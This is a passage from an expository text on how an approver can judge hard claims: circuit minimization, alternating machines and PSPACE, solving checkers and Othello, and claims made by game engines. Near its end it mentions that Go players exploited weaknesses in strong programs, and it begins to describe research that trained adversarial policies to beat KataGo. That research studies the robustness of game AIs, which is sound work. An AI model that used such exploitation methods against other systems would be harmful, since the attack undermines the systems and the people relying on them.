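For ordinary truth tables without blanks, the question was still open in November 2025, according to *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025), which explores whether Ilango's technique for partial functions could work there too. Kabanets and Cai showed in 2000 that proving MCSP NP-complete under the usual reductions would also prove that some problem in EXPTIME has no polynomial-size circuits. This is one reason for the difficulty, because that lower bound seems far out of reach. In March 2025, *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) listed even weaker bounds as unproven. Allender,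 Holden and Kabanets point out that the 2000 result isn't strong evidence against NP-completeness, since most theorists believe the lower bound anyway.

The same paper mentions an obstacle to NP-hardness when s is small. Very few functions have very small circuits, so very few truth tables are "yes" instances, and a problem with so few "yes" instances can't be NP-hard unless the hierarchy collapses.

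The best evidence that MCSP is hard is Allender and Das's 2014 proof that a fast algorithm for it would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in the class SZK, which includes deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. None of this gives the approver a certificate for "no smaller circuit exists", even if the approver has the full truth table.

### Searching with counterexamples

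In practice, engineers often look for a smaller formula with a method called counterexample-guided synthesis. It splits the two quantifiers between two searches, one for candidates and one for inputs:

1. Find a formula within the size limit that gives the right output on every test so far. At the start there are no tests.
2. Search for an input on which this candidate differs from the original.
3. If there is one, add it to the tests with the original's output, and go back to step 1.
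4. If there is none, the candidate is equivalent to the original. If step 1 finds no candidate, nothing within the size limit is equivalent.

Here is a run for F = "(x and y) or (x and z)" with a size limit of 3. Each input gives the values of x, y and z in that order.

| Round | Candidate | Input where it differs from F | F's output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | x and y | 101 | 1 |
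| 3 | z | 001 | 0 |
| 4 | x and z | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | x and (y or z) | none | |

In round 5 the second search goes through all eight inputs and finds no difference, so the method has found an equivalent formula of size 3.

If the limit is lowered to 2, there are 32 candidates up to equivalence: the constants 0 and 1, the three variables and their negations, and 24 formulas that join two different variables, each possibly negated, with "and" or "or". The same four tests rule out all of them, so no formula of size 2 or less is equivalent to F. The constants fail because the tests require both outputs, and each single variable or negation fails at least one test. An "and" has to be true on 101 and 110, so both of its parts have to be true on both inputs, but x is the only variable or negation that is. An "or" has to be false on 100 and 001, so both of its parts have to be false on both inputs,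 but y is the only variable or negation that is.

That conclusion depends on two things: F's outputs on the four tests and the completeness of the list of 32 candidates. The outputs are easy to check. The completeness of the list is the "for every smaller formula" part of the claim, and the search has to cover it in full. (For this F there is a shortcut. The output depends on x, y and z, so any equivalent formula must mention all three. This gives a lower bound that matches the formula of size 3, but most formulas have no such convenient bound.)

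If the search for inputs misses a difference, the method returns a wrong formula, and anyone who later runs it on that input will see the mistake. But no output can reveal the mistake when the search for candidates misses a smaller formula and the method reports that none exists. This can happen without any bug, since engineers often save time by searching only formulas of a certain shape. The approver should ask which candidates the search covered. If a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment) did the search, the approver should also ask for the proof of unsatisfiability that many solvers can write out. A separate program can check it, though the proof may be enormous.

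Most wrong candidates are quick to eliminate, but there are a great many of them. *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers* (2023) estimates that an exhaustive search checks fewer than two inputs per candidate on average, if the candidates behave like random formulas. *Minimal Boolean Formulas* instead computes the smallest formula for every function of a given number of variables at once, by adapting a standard shortest-path algorithm. However, the number of functions grows quickly, from 256 for three variables to about 4.3 billion for five and 18 billion billion for six.

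Choosing the tests more cleverly can't keep the process short in every case unless the hierarchy collapses. Suppose that whenever a formula has no smaller equivalent, some list of polynomially many tests rules out every smaller formula. The claim that no smaller equivalent exists would then be a Σ2 claim: "there is a list of tests such that every smaller formula fails at least one". But deciding whether a formula has no equivalent of size at most k is Π2-complete, and a Π2-complete problem can't be in Σ2 unless the hierarchy collapses.

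### Smaller than before and smallest possible

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method from 1969 twice takes 49. (Both counts are for methods that still work when the entries are themselves matrices, which is what makes them useful for larger problems.)

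Anyone can check that the new method is correct and uses fewer multiplications, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it or trusting AlphaEvolve. Each of the 16 entries of the result should be a particular sum of products of one entry from each matrix. There are 256 such products, so the checker expands the formulas for all 16 entries and compares 4,096 coefficients with the correct values.

The claim that 48 is the smallest possible number is different, because it means that every method with 47 multiplications gets at least one coefficient wrong. AlphaEvolve samples promising candidates, not all of them, so its failure to find a method with 47 would be only weak evidence that none exists. The answer may also depend on the arithmetic. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

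Most optimized code is harder to check than this. For such code, "shorter and equivalent" is a coNP claim, like the claim that a sorting program has no bugs, but it is still much easier for the approver to judge than "shortest possible". Chip designers mostly settle for the weaker claim. Buchfuhrer notes that they routinely shrink fairly large circuits with heuristics, which look for improvements but don't guarantee the best result.

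The same choice comes up when a company explains how its AI system makes decisions, the problem that led Jaakkola to formula minimization. For a classifier described by a formula, he defines the best fully faithful explanation of its overall behaviour as the smallest equivalent formula. A company that offers such an explanation is claiming that the formula matches the classifier on every input and that no shorter formula does. The approver should insist on evidence for the first claim, since an unfaithful explanation can mislead people about how the system will treat them. If the second claim is false, people only have to read a slightly longer formula than necessary.

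## Claims with many rounds: alternating machines and polynomial space

The claim that no smaller formula exists switches quantifiers once. A claim that a system can withstand an opponent who reacts to its answers switches them at every turn, so the number of switches grows with the length of the exchange. Counting quantifier blocks puts such a claim in PSPACE. PSPACE is defined by a limit on memory, and the connection between taking turns and memory is not obvious. The approver can also get an idea of how much evidence to expect from the proof of that connection.

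### Alternating machines

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a program and a tape that it reads and writes one cell at a time. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine: the point it has reached in the program, the contents of the tape and its place on the tape. In an ordinary machine, each configuration has at most one successor. The alternating Turing machine, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined in *Alternation* (1981), allows several successors and gives each configuration a value by these rules:

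- An accepting configuration has the value 1 and a rejecting one has the value 0. Both end the computation.
- An existential configuration has the value 1 if at least one of its successors does.
- A universal configuration has the value 1 if all of its successors do.

The machine accepts its input if the starting configuration has the value 1. It behaves like a parallel computer that starts a copy of itself for each successor, waits for the copies to finish, and combines their answers with "or" or "and". The number of copies can be exponential, so the machine is useful for defining problems but impractical to build. The nondeterministic machines that define NP are the special case with no universal configurations, and Fortnow remarks that "existential machine" would be a better name for them.

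Some copies might run forever. Chandra and colleagues give such a configuration a third value, "undecided", unless its other successors determine its value. For example, a universal configuration with one rejecting successor has the value 0 even if another successor never stops.

Here is a small claim to evaluate by hand:

There is an a such that for every b there is a c with (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c).

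The machine chooses a in an existential configuration, b in a universal one and c in an existential one, and then evaluates the formula. These choices give eight possible endings, which the table combines from left to right.

| a | b | Formula if c = 0 | Formula if c = 1 | Does some c work? | Does every b have a c that works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | |
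| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | |

Since a = 1 works, the starting configuration has the value 1 and the claim is true.

The same computation is a game between a proponent, who wants the claim to be true and makes the "there exists" choices, and a challenger, who makes the "for every" choices. The proponent wins here by playing a = 1 and then setting c to the opposite of b. More generally, Fortnow describes a game in which two players take turns writing down bits for a polynomial number of steps, and a fixed polynomial-time judge then names the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is the same as deciding whether an alternating machine accepts in polynomial time.

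### Playing out every game in little memory

Suppose an alternating machine always stops after a polynomial number of steps. An ordinary program can then find the value of the starting configuration by exploring the tree of choices depth first. It follows one line of play to the end, backs up to the last choice, tries the alternative, and so on.

The program doesn't need to store the values it has already found. If an existential configuration has a successor with the value 1, the program can stop checking the others and return 1 to the level above. So if it is still checking, all the earlier successors had the value 0. The same works for universal configurations with 0 and 1 exchanged. The program only has to store the current configuration and the list of choices that led to it, and it can reuse that memory for the next line of play. Chandra and colleagues prove that memory proportional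 to the alternating machine's running time is enough.

For a game with 60 one-bit choices, the program needs 60 bits to record its position in the tree, plus enough memory to judge one finished game. It may still have to judge 2^60 games, but PSPACE limits only memory.

### Checking a long computation in a few rounds

The other half of the proof starts from an ordinary program that uses s bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program and on the tape. It has at most 2^s configurations. If it returned to an earlier one, it would loop forever, so if it stops, it does so within 2^s steps. An alternating machine can't follow that many steps in polynomial time, but it can simulate a game about them.

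The proponent claims that configuration A leads to configuration B in 2^k steps. A program that stops early stays in its last configuration. The proponent names a configuration M and claims that the program is in M halfway through. The challenger picks one half, from A to M or from M to B, and the game continues with that half. After k rounds only one step is left, and a checker can compare the two configurations directly.

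If the original claim is true, the proponent can name the real midpoint every time, and both halves will be true. If it is false, every choice of M leaves at least one half false, and the challenger can pick a false half.

Suppose a computation of 1,024 steps ends in rejection, but the proponent has a forged record of it that ends in acceptance. The record is correct up to step 699, the move from step 699 to step 700 breaks the program's rules, and every later step follows correctly from the false configuration at step 700. The challenger has run the program, so it can tell which midpoints are real.

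| Round | Midpoint | Is it real? | Half that the challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 512 | yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | step 768 | no | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | step 640 | yes | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | step 704 | no | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | step 672 | yes | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | step 688 | yes | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | step 696 | yes | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | step 700 | no | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | step 698 | yes | 698 to 700 |
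| 10 | step 699 | yes | 699 to 700 |

The remaining stretch always starts at a real configuration and ends at a false one. After ten rounds, the stretch is a single step, and the checker detects that this step breaks the rules.

With s bits of memory, the game lasts about s rounds and the proponent writes about s bits in each, so the game takes time proportional to s². For a program with 1,000 bits of memory, about a million bits of play settle a question about up to 2^1000 steps. Sudan (2003) writes the procedure in three lines, which guess the middle configuration and then check both halves. The idea goes back to Savitch, who used it to show that if a machine that guesses can solve a problem with s bits of memory, an ordinary program can solve it with about s² bits. The same idea explains why finding a plan is in PSPACE even without a limit on the plan's length. In a world with 30 yes-or-no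 variables, a plan of 2^30 steps takes 30 rounds to examine.

The two halves of the proof together show that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE.

One play of this game doesn't give an approver a proof, though, because the equality assumes that both sides play perfectly. A challenger who picks halves at random would reach the forged step in only one game out of 1,024, and in the rest the checker would get a valid step.

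### Why quantified Boolean formulas are complete for PSPACE

In a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), such as the one with a, b and c, "for every" or "there exists" binds each variable. The depth-first search uses polynomial memory to decide whether such a formula is true, so the problem is in PSPACE. To show that the problem is also PSPACE-complete, we need to translate any computation that uses polynomial memory into a QBF of polynomial length.

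The midpoint game almost does this. Let R_k(A, B) mean that A leads to B in 2^k steps. The obvious formula is

R_k(A, B) = there is an M such that R_(k−1)(A, M) and R_(k−1)(M, B).

The trouble is that each level contains two copies of the level below, as Minea (2019) points out in a lecture on PSPACE. For the 1,024-step computation, the full formula contains 1,024 copies of the test for a single step, so it is as long as a record of the computation. A "for every" makes one copy do the work of two:

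R_k(A, B) = there is an M such that for every X and Y, if (X, Y) is (A, M) or (M, B), then R_(k−1)(X, Y).

X and Y range over all pairs of configurations, but the "if" makes the formula automatically true for every pair except the two halves. The new quantifier therefore represents the challenger's choice of half. Each level now adds a piece whose length is proportional to that of a configuration, so the length of the whole formula is roughly proportional to s². The 1,024-step computation needs ten such pieces and a single copy of the one-step test. That test is also short, because one step changes only the cell under the machine's head, the head's position on the tape and the machine's place in the program.

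Stockmeyer and Meyer proved this completeness result before anyone had defined alternating machines. Fortnow writes that they had found a new way to view memory without realizing it. Their result holds even when the formula inside the quantifiers is a list of conditions with three variables each, as in 3-SAT. QBF therefore plays the same role for PSPACE as satisfiability does for NP.

### Evidence for a claim with many rounds

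PSPACE is closed under complement, so the denial of a PSPACE claim is also a PSPACE claim. If we reverse the final answer of an ordinary program that decides the claim, it decides the denial. In the game, the players swap roles and the judge's verdict flips. For instance, the denial of the small claim above is "for every a there is a b such that for every c the formula is false".

This removes an advantage the approver has with coNP claims such as "this code has no bugs", which a critic can refute by showing a bug. With a general PSPACE claim, the proponent and critic are in the same position. If every true QBF had a certificate, NP would equal PSPACE and every false QBF would have a certificate too. The lecture notes *14.4. PSPACE-Complete Problems* observe that no short, easily checked evidence for true QBFs is apparent.

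The natural evidence is a strategy tree, which lists a reply to every sequence of moves the other side could make. Suppose the two sides take turns choosing n bits, with n even and the proponent first. A strategy for the proponent has 2^(n/2) branches, out of 2^n possible games, because it must allow for every choice of the other side's n/2 bits. To write it down, the proponent needs one bit for the first move, two for the second (one for each possible reply from the other side), four for the third, and so on, for a total of 2^(n/2) − 1 bits. The approver then has to check that the proponent wins on every branch.

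| Bits chosen in turn | Possible games | Branches in a strategy | Time to check at a billion branches a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 60 | about 10^18 | about a billion | about one second |
| 120 | about 10^36 | about 10^18 | about 36 years |
| 200 | about 10^60 | about 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

So a strategy tree is worth asking for at 60 bits, even though the approver could not have played out all the games. At 120 bits, the tree is infeasible. To show that the claim is false, a critic needs a counter-strategy with the same number of branches.

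Some strategies are much shorter than their trees. The strategy "set c to the opposite of b" would still fit on one line if the game repeated that exchange a hundred times. Whether a strategy fits in a small circuit matters a great deal when the approver is judging a fixed policy. Interactive proofs also avoid the need to read a large tree, because the approver questions a prover about the claim instead of reading a strategy.

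### A fixed number of rounds

Claims with a fixed number k of quantifier blocks stay inside the polynomial hierarchy. Chandra and colleagues show that Σk and Πk contain exactly the languages that alternating machines accept in polynomial time with at most k blocks of choices.

A strategy tree can be large even when the number of rounds is fixed. "For every x there is a y", with 60 bits in each, has only two blocks, but its strategy must contain a reply to each of 2^60 challenges. The size of the tree depends on how many sequences of moves the challenger has, and the approver can often count these. If an attacker has four options on each of ten turns, there are 4^10 sequences, or about a million. At one second per replay, checking them all takes 12 days. With 20 turns, it takes about 35,000 years. When the number of sequences is polynomial, the strategy tree is a certificate and the claim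 is in NP, like the roster claim with at most three absences and weekly hour limits.

A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would make every claim in the hierarchy easy, because the number of rounds is fixed and the algorithm could remove the quantifier blocks one at a time. As far as anyone knows, it would not do the same for PSPACE, where the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the input. Each removal can make the remaining test polynomially longer, and polynomially many such increases can compound into an exponential one.

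An approver also can't expect a general method for rewriting a claim with many rounds as one with, say, five blocks. Such a method would put QBF in the fifth level of the hierarchy, and since every problem in PSPACE translates into QBF, the hierarchy would collapse to that level. Fortnow notes more generally that if the hierarchy equals PSPACE, it collapses to some fixed level.

### The length of the exchange and the size of the state

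So far the limit has been on the number of moves. Chandra and colleagues also consider limiting the machine's memory instead. In a game, this limits the size of the state, meaning everything the players and the judge need to carry over from one move to the next.

| Limit on the game | Deciding whether the proponent can win |
|---|---|
| polynomially many moves | PSPACE |
| a state of logarithmic size, any number of moves | P |
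| a state of polynomial size, any number of moves | EXPTIME |

A state of logarithmic size has room for only a few pointers into the input, so there are only polynomially many such states. A program can therefore list them all and work backwards from the finished games in polynomial time. For states of polynomial size, the same method can take exponential time.

To prove the other direction, we need a game with a small state that can represent a long computation. The proponent claims that a certain cell of the tape holds a certain symbol at time t. That symbol depends on only a few neighbouring symbols at time t − 1 (four in the version that Chandra and colleagues use). The proponent names all four, the checker confirms that they produce the claimed symbol, and the challenger picks one for the proponent to defend next. If the original claim is false, at least one of the four must be wrong,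 so the challenger can follow the error back to time 0, where the checker compares the claimed symbol with the input.

For the 1,024-step computation, the state of this game is a time, a place on the tape and a symbol, which takes about 20 bits plus the symbol. The game can last 1,024 rounds, whereas the midpoint game takes only ten but needs a whole configuration in each. Even when the computation has exponentially many steps, the game's state has polynomial size, because the time and the place are numbers with polynomially many digits. This is why games with such states and no limit on the number of moves capture all of EXPTIME.

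An approver should therefore ask whether a claim about an adaptive opponent limits the number of turns. Without a limit, the problem can be EXPTIME-complete, and so provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P ≠ EXPTIME. PSPACE-complete problems are only conjectured to have no such algorithm. Fortnow's example is checkers on boards of any size, which is PSPACE-complete with a polynomial limit on turns and EXPTIME-complete under the usual rules, which set no such limit.

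A long game can be easier to decide than this when one side makes many moves in a row. Chandra and colleagues include a theorem by Borodin for games in which the state has size S and the turn passes at most A times. An ordinary program can decide such a game with memory proportional to A·S + S², however many moves each side makes before handing over. The program uses the midpoint method to find which positions a player can reach alone, and explores the handovers depth first.

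Suppose a warehouse robot has a state of 200 bits and may take billions of steps between disturbances, and an adversary can disturb it 50 times. There are about 100 handovers, so the program needs on the order of 100·200 + 200² = 60,000 bits of memory to check the claim that the robot can always finish its job. The program could still run for longer than anyone can wait. But if the number of disturbances grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the claim is in PSPACE, even with no limit on the robot's steps.

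## Judging a claimed winning move

A chess engine sacrifices its queen and announces mate in four. The claim is that for every Black reply, White has a move such that for every second reply, White has another, and so on until White's fourth move gives mate. The approver notices that Black can bring back a rook to defend the king, and sees no mate after that. The rook move may be an excellent reply, but pointing to it doesn't refute the claim. Someone still has to show that after the rook move, Black can escape mate in four whatever White plays.

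### Counting the lines on each side

Suppose both sides have 30 legal moves at every turn. After White's first move, each side has three moves left. To prove the claim, the engine must give one good answer to each of Black's 30 replies, and do the same at the next two turns, so the proof has 30^3 = 27,000 lines, all ending in mate. A critic needs only one Black move at each turn but must answer all 30 White moves, so a refutation also has 27,000 lines, none of which may end in mate. Trying every move for both sides would take 30^6 lines, or 729 million.

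In practice, a true claim of forced mate is often much easier to prove than a false one is to refute. If White mates in four moves, all of them checks, and Black has two legal replies to each of the first three, the proof has eight lines, which a club player can check in a few minutes. To refute a false claim of this kind, a critic would still have to cover all of White's other moves, including the quiet ones.

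To refute the claim that a move wins, the critic must show that Black can avoid losing however long the game lasts. Refuting a claimed mate in four isn't enough, since White may still have a mate in nine.

A draw takes more evidence than a win, because the approver needs to know that neither side can do better. The proof consists of two strategies, one that guarantees White at least a draw and one that does the same for Black. With b legal moves at each turn and d turns left, the two strategies have b^⌈d/2⌉ and b^⌊d/2⌋ lines, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They share exactly one line, in which both sides follow their strategies. The smallest proof therefore has

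b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

lines, which is 53,999 for b = 30 and d = 6. Knuth and Moore published this formula in 1975. It also gives the least work that any program can do to find the value of such a tree, as Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, explain. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game programs, reaches this minimum if it always tries the best move first. It drops a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is no better than an alternative it has already examined.

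In real games, different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so a program can reuse its earlier result. Plaat and colleagues found that this reuse shrinks the smallest tree about fourfold for chess at a depth of nine turns, and about ninefold for checkers at a depth of 15. Reuse helps less in Othello, where one move can flip many discs.

They also found that programs overlook smaller proofs because they stop at the first move that settles a position. In one of their chess examples, a series of checks wins the queen, and another move leads to a small positional advantage. Either may be enough, but the checks leave the opponent few replies, so proving that they work takes far fewer lines. An engine that has to convince an approver should therefore prefer winning moves with smaller proofs.

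### The Geography game

In the children's game Geography, players take turns naming cities. Each city must start with the last letter of the one before, nobody may repeat a city, and a player who can't continue loses. Generalized Geography replaces the cities with any set of dots joined by arrows. The players take turns moving a token along an arrow to a dot it hasn't visited. Schaefer proved in 1978 that deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

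The proof turns a quantified Boolean formula into a set of dots and arrows. Here is a shortened version of the usual construction for the formula

there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y).

| Dot | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| start | x = 1, x = 0 |
| x = 1 | A |
| x = 0 | A |
| A | B |
| B | y = 1, y = 0 |
| y = 1 | C |
| y = 0 | C |
| C | first bracket, second bracket |
| first bracket (x or y) | x = 0, y = 0 |
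| second bracket (x or not y) | x = 0, y = 1 |

The first player chooses a value for x. The second player moves to A, the first moves to B, and the second chooses a value for y. The first player then moves to C, and the second picks a bracket that is supposed to be false.

The arrows from a bracket lead to the values that would make its parts false. If the bracket is false, the token has already visited all of them, so the first player is stuck and loses. If some part is true, the first player can move to the value that would make it false, which the token hasn't visited. The only arrow from there leads to A or C, where the token has already been, so the second player loses.

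In this example, "x = 1" is a winning move because the first player can finish by moving to "x = 0", whichever value of y and whichever bracket the second player chooses. The other first move, "x = 0", loses because the second player can then choose y = 0 and the first bracket, whose arrows both lead to visited dots.

A formula with n variables and m brackets needs 4n + m dots. If the quantifiers don't alternate properly, dummy variables can fix the order of turns. A fast method for judging winning moves in Geography would therefore give a fast way to decide every quantified Boolean formula, and with it every problem in PSPACE. The Geography problem is itself in PSPACE, because the token can't visit a dot twice and so the game ends within as many moves as there are dots.

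If players may move both ways along the links, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins, as Fraenkel, Scheinerman and Ullman showed in 1993. The algorithm uses matchings, which pair up linked dots so that no dot is in two pairs. The first player can win exactly when every largest possible matching includes the starting dot. To win, the first player picks one of these matchings and always moves to the current dot's partner. This strategy can be written as a single list of pairs instead of an exponentially large tree. But if the players use up links instead of dots, the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

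### Boards of any size

Chess on an ordinary board has finitely many positions, so its complexity can't grow with the size of the input. Theorists instead study chess on n-by-n boards and ask how hard it is to decide whether a player can force a win from a given position.

| Game | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | played on any graph | PSPACE-complete (Even and Tarjan, 1976) |
| Hex | n-by-n board | PSPACE-complete (Reisch, 1981) |
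| Othello | n-by-n board | PSPACE-complete (Iwata and Kasai, 1994) |
| Go | proof needs no ko fights | PSPACE-hard (Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980) |
| Go | Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete (Robson, 1983) |
| Chess | polynomial limit on the length of the game | PSPACE-complete (Storer, 1983) |
| Chess | no limit | EXPTIME-complete (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) |
| Checkers | no limit | EXPTIME-complete (Robson, 1984) |

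(A ko is a spot where the two sides could capture a single stone back and forth forever. The Japanese rule forbids recapturing it immediately.)

Game length largely explains the table. In Hex and Othello, every move fills a cell, so a game has at most n² moves and the problem is in PSPACE. Chess and checkers pieces can keep moving around the board, and on a large board a forced win may take exponentially many moves. A position has polynomial size, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

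Adding a drawing rule can bring the problem back to PSPACE. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The 16 pawns can make at most six moves each and there are at most 30 captures, so the count restarts at most 126 times. If someone always claims the draw, the game ends within 127 × 50 = 6,350 moves by each side. The same calculation for an n-by-n board gives a polynomial limit on the game's length.

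None of this shows how hard it is to judge a particular position on an 8-by-8 board, which could be as simple as a mate in one. The hardness proofs use specially built positions that encode formulas and look nothing like positions from real games. EXPTIME-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method that works for all positions on all board sizes, but an approver only needs a method that works on the 8-by-8 board.

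Hex shows that a question about one position can be easy when the general problem is hard. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy from the empty board. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, making another arbitrary move whenever the strategy's next cell is already occupied. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so both players would be able to force a win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have the winning strategy. This proof is short and works on boards of every size, but it doesn't identify a winning first move. An approver who accepts it may still have no idea how to judge a claim that a particular first move wins.

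### Endgame tables and the solution of checkers

Game researchers call Hex on large boards ultra-weakly solved, because they know which player wins but not how. A game is weakly solved if they also have a strategy that achieves the result from the start, and strongly solved if they know the result of every position that can arise.

The largest strong solutions cover only the ends of games. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a table of all 39 trillion checkers positions with at most ten pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The team solved every position with one piece, then used those results to solve every position with two, and so on. In chess, such tables cover all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included.

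If an endgame table is correct, it turns a long alternating claim into a lookup. In a game where positions can't repeat, a program can check each entry against the entries one move later. A position marked as a win must have at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent, and every move from a position marked as a loss must lead to a position that the opponent wins. This test isn't enough in checkers, where positions can repeat, because a cycle of positions could be marked as wins and losses that justify one another even though the players could repeat the cycle forever without anyone winning. To rule this out, the table needs to give the number of moves to the win, which must fall as the winning line is played. The checkers table leaves this number out. For one of its positions, other researchers found a forced win that takes 279 turns.

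Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers from the starting position by combining the table with a forward search. One program tracked the unfinished proof and chose positions to examine, and two others tried to settle each position by searching ahead to positions in the table. Early on, the first program treated every position with a high enough estimated score as won. It then raised the threshold step by step until only proven wins counted. The program used the estimates to decide where to search first, but the finished proof doesn't depend on them.

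The result is a draw. The team needed to settle only 19 of about 300 three-move openings, and the forward search examined about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions. The computation ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of several years, and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

A complete record of the proof would have filled many tens of terabytes, so the team kept only the top of the tree, about ten million positions. When somebody follows a line past those positions, a program takes about two minutes to recompute the rest. Anyone who wants to check the whole result must therefore redo most of the search. Schaeffer told the reporter Kenneth Chang that the result was "a computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof".

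The team checked its results for consistency, had others verify parts of the computation independently, and compared the main lines with human analysis. It also argued that an isolated error 40 turns deep would almost certainly not change the final result. This is plausible for random hardware faults, but a programming error is more worrying because it could bias the results for many positions in the same direction. For example, a search that mishandles repeated positions can wrongly count some of them as draws, which would favour the result the team eventually got. The team knew of this danger and developed a new algorithm to prevent it.

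### Othello

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced that Othello on the standard 8-by-8 board is also a draw. He began with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, counting mirror images and rotations once. Edax, an existing Othello engine, estimated the value of each, usually in ten seconds. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw.

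To prove those estimates, his program broke them down into about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified Edax searched to the end of the game. The search covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. All 2,587 estimates were right.

Outsiders have checked the method more than the computation. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, examined the modification and approved it in *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a TalkChess forum discussion started by the user ernest. According to *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (Yamana 山名, 2024), nobody had peer reviewed or replicated the result as of the end of November 2023. Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023) had given the same warning about three weeks before that date.

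Takizawa acknowledges that hardware faults are possible, although most of the computers had error-correcting memory. He published his code and raw outputs, so anyone can repeat part of the work. At the speed he reports for Edax, solving an average position with 36 empty squares takes about half a minute on one 3 GHz core. Solving all the positions again would take about 1,300 years on that core, or about seven weeks on 10,000 such cores.

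The proof guarantees that a player never loses, but not that the player will take advantage of an opponent's mistake. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a stronger standard, under which the solution must give the best move after any mistakes by one side, as long as the other side has played perfectly. The paper meets this standard for Othello on a 6-by-6 board. A program needs a table of 97 million positions to play this well. The table includes a full strategy for each side, so it is also enough to confirm the value of the starting position. But a checker needs 42.9 billion more positions to confirm all the other values in the table, mostly to show that the moves the program didn't choose are no better. An approver who only needs to know that a move wins should therefore not ask for proof that it is the best move.

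### A move from a superhuman engine

When an engine reports "mate in 12", it should mean that the engine has an answer to every defence, whereas a score such as +6 is an estimate, even if such scores have been reliable in the past. The programs that solved checkers labelled every result as proven, partly proven or heuristic, and an approver can ask for the same labels.

If the engine has a proof, a small program that knows only the rules can check it. The program could go through the 27,000 lines of the mate in four in well under a second, and the approver wouldn't need to trust the engine. For a longer win, the lines can end at positions in an endgame table instead of at mate. The engine can trade pieces where this keeps the win, so that the lines reach the table sooner.

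When no proof is short enough, the approver can let a strong opponent play against the engine from the position after its move. If the engine wins many of these games, that is some evidence for the claim, but the opponent may have missed the right defence. If the engine fails to win, the move may still have been good and the engine may have made a mistake later. The approver can also compare these results with games played from the position after another reasonable move. If the engine wins those just as often, the results may show only that it is stronger than its opponent.

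A second engine's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the two engines make the same mistakes. Suppose each engine misjudges 1% of such positions. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge one position in 10,000. But if half of each engine's errors come from a weakness they share, both will misjudge at least one in 200. Engines that learned from similar games or use the same search methods probably share many weaknesses.

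Stronger engines still have this problem. Edax's perfect record on the 2,587 Othello positions suggests that a strong engine's estimates deserve a lot of weight in the opening. But deeper in the game, its quick estimates were sometimes wrong, and the program had to correct them and search further. Takizawa suspects large systematic errors in positions unlikely to come up in real games, and found that much of the work went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost. He concludes that no estimated lead is large enough to let a solver skip the proof. Go players have exploited a similar weakness by steering very strong programs into unusual positions.

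Disagreement is often more useful to the approver. When a stronger engine rejects the move, it can output the reply it rates as a refutation, and the first engine can search for an answer. If the first engine then lowers its estimate, the approver has a good reason to reject the move, even without a full refutation. If the first engine finds a convincing answer, that objection is resolved, but another reply might still refute the claim.

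## Judging a fixed policy instead of a position

The engine's announcement of mate in four was a claim about a position, that White can force mate from it. Its maker could instead claim that the engine itself always gives mate within four moves from that position. This is a claim about a policy, which is a fixed, runnable rule that picks a response in every situation. A critic needed 27,000 lines to refute the claim about the position, but can refute the claim about the engine with just Black's three replies from one game in which the engine fails to give mate. The approver sets up the position, enters the three replies and sees what the engine does.

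The claim about the position has a "there is a move" at each of White's turns. A deterministic engine fixes each of those moves, so the claim about the engine is just "for every sequence of replies, the resulting game ends in mate". If the game lasts polynomially many moves and the engine picks each move in polynomial time, this is a coNP claim, like the claim that a sorting program has no bugs.

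If the policy always wins, the position is a win. But if the policy loses a game, the position may still be a win, because a better policy may exist. In the earlier example, "there is an a such that for every b there is a c with (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)", the policy "set a and c to 1" loses when b = 1. The formula is still true, since setting a to 1 and c to the opposite of b always wins.

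### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

A policy can be far stronger than any human and still have flaws of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

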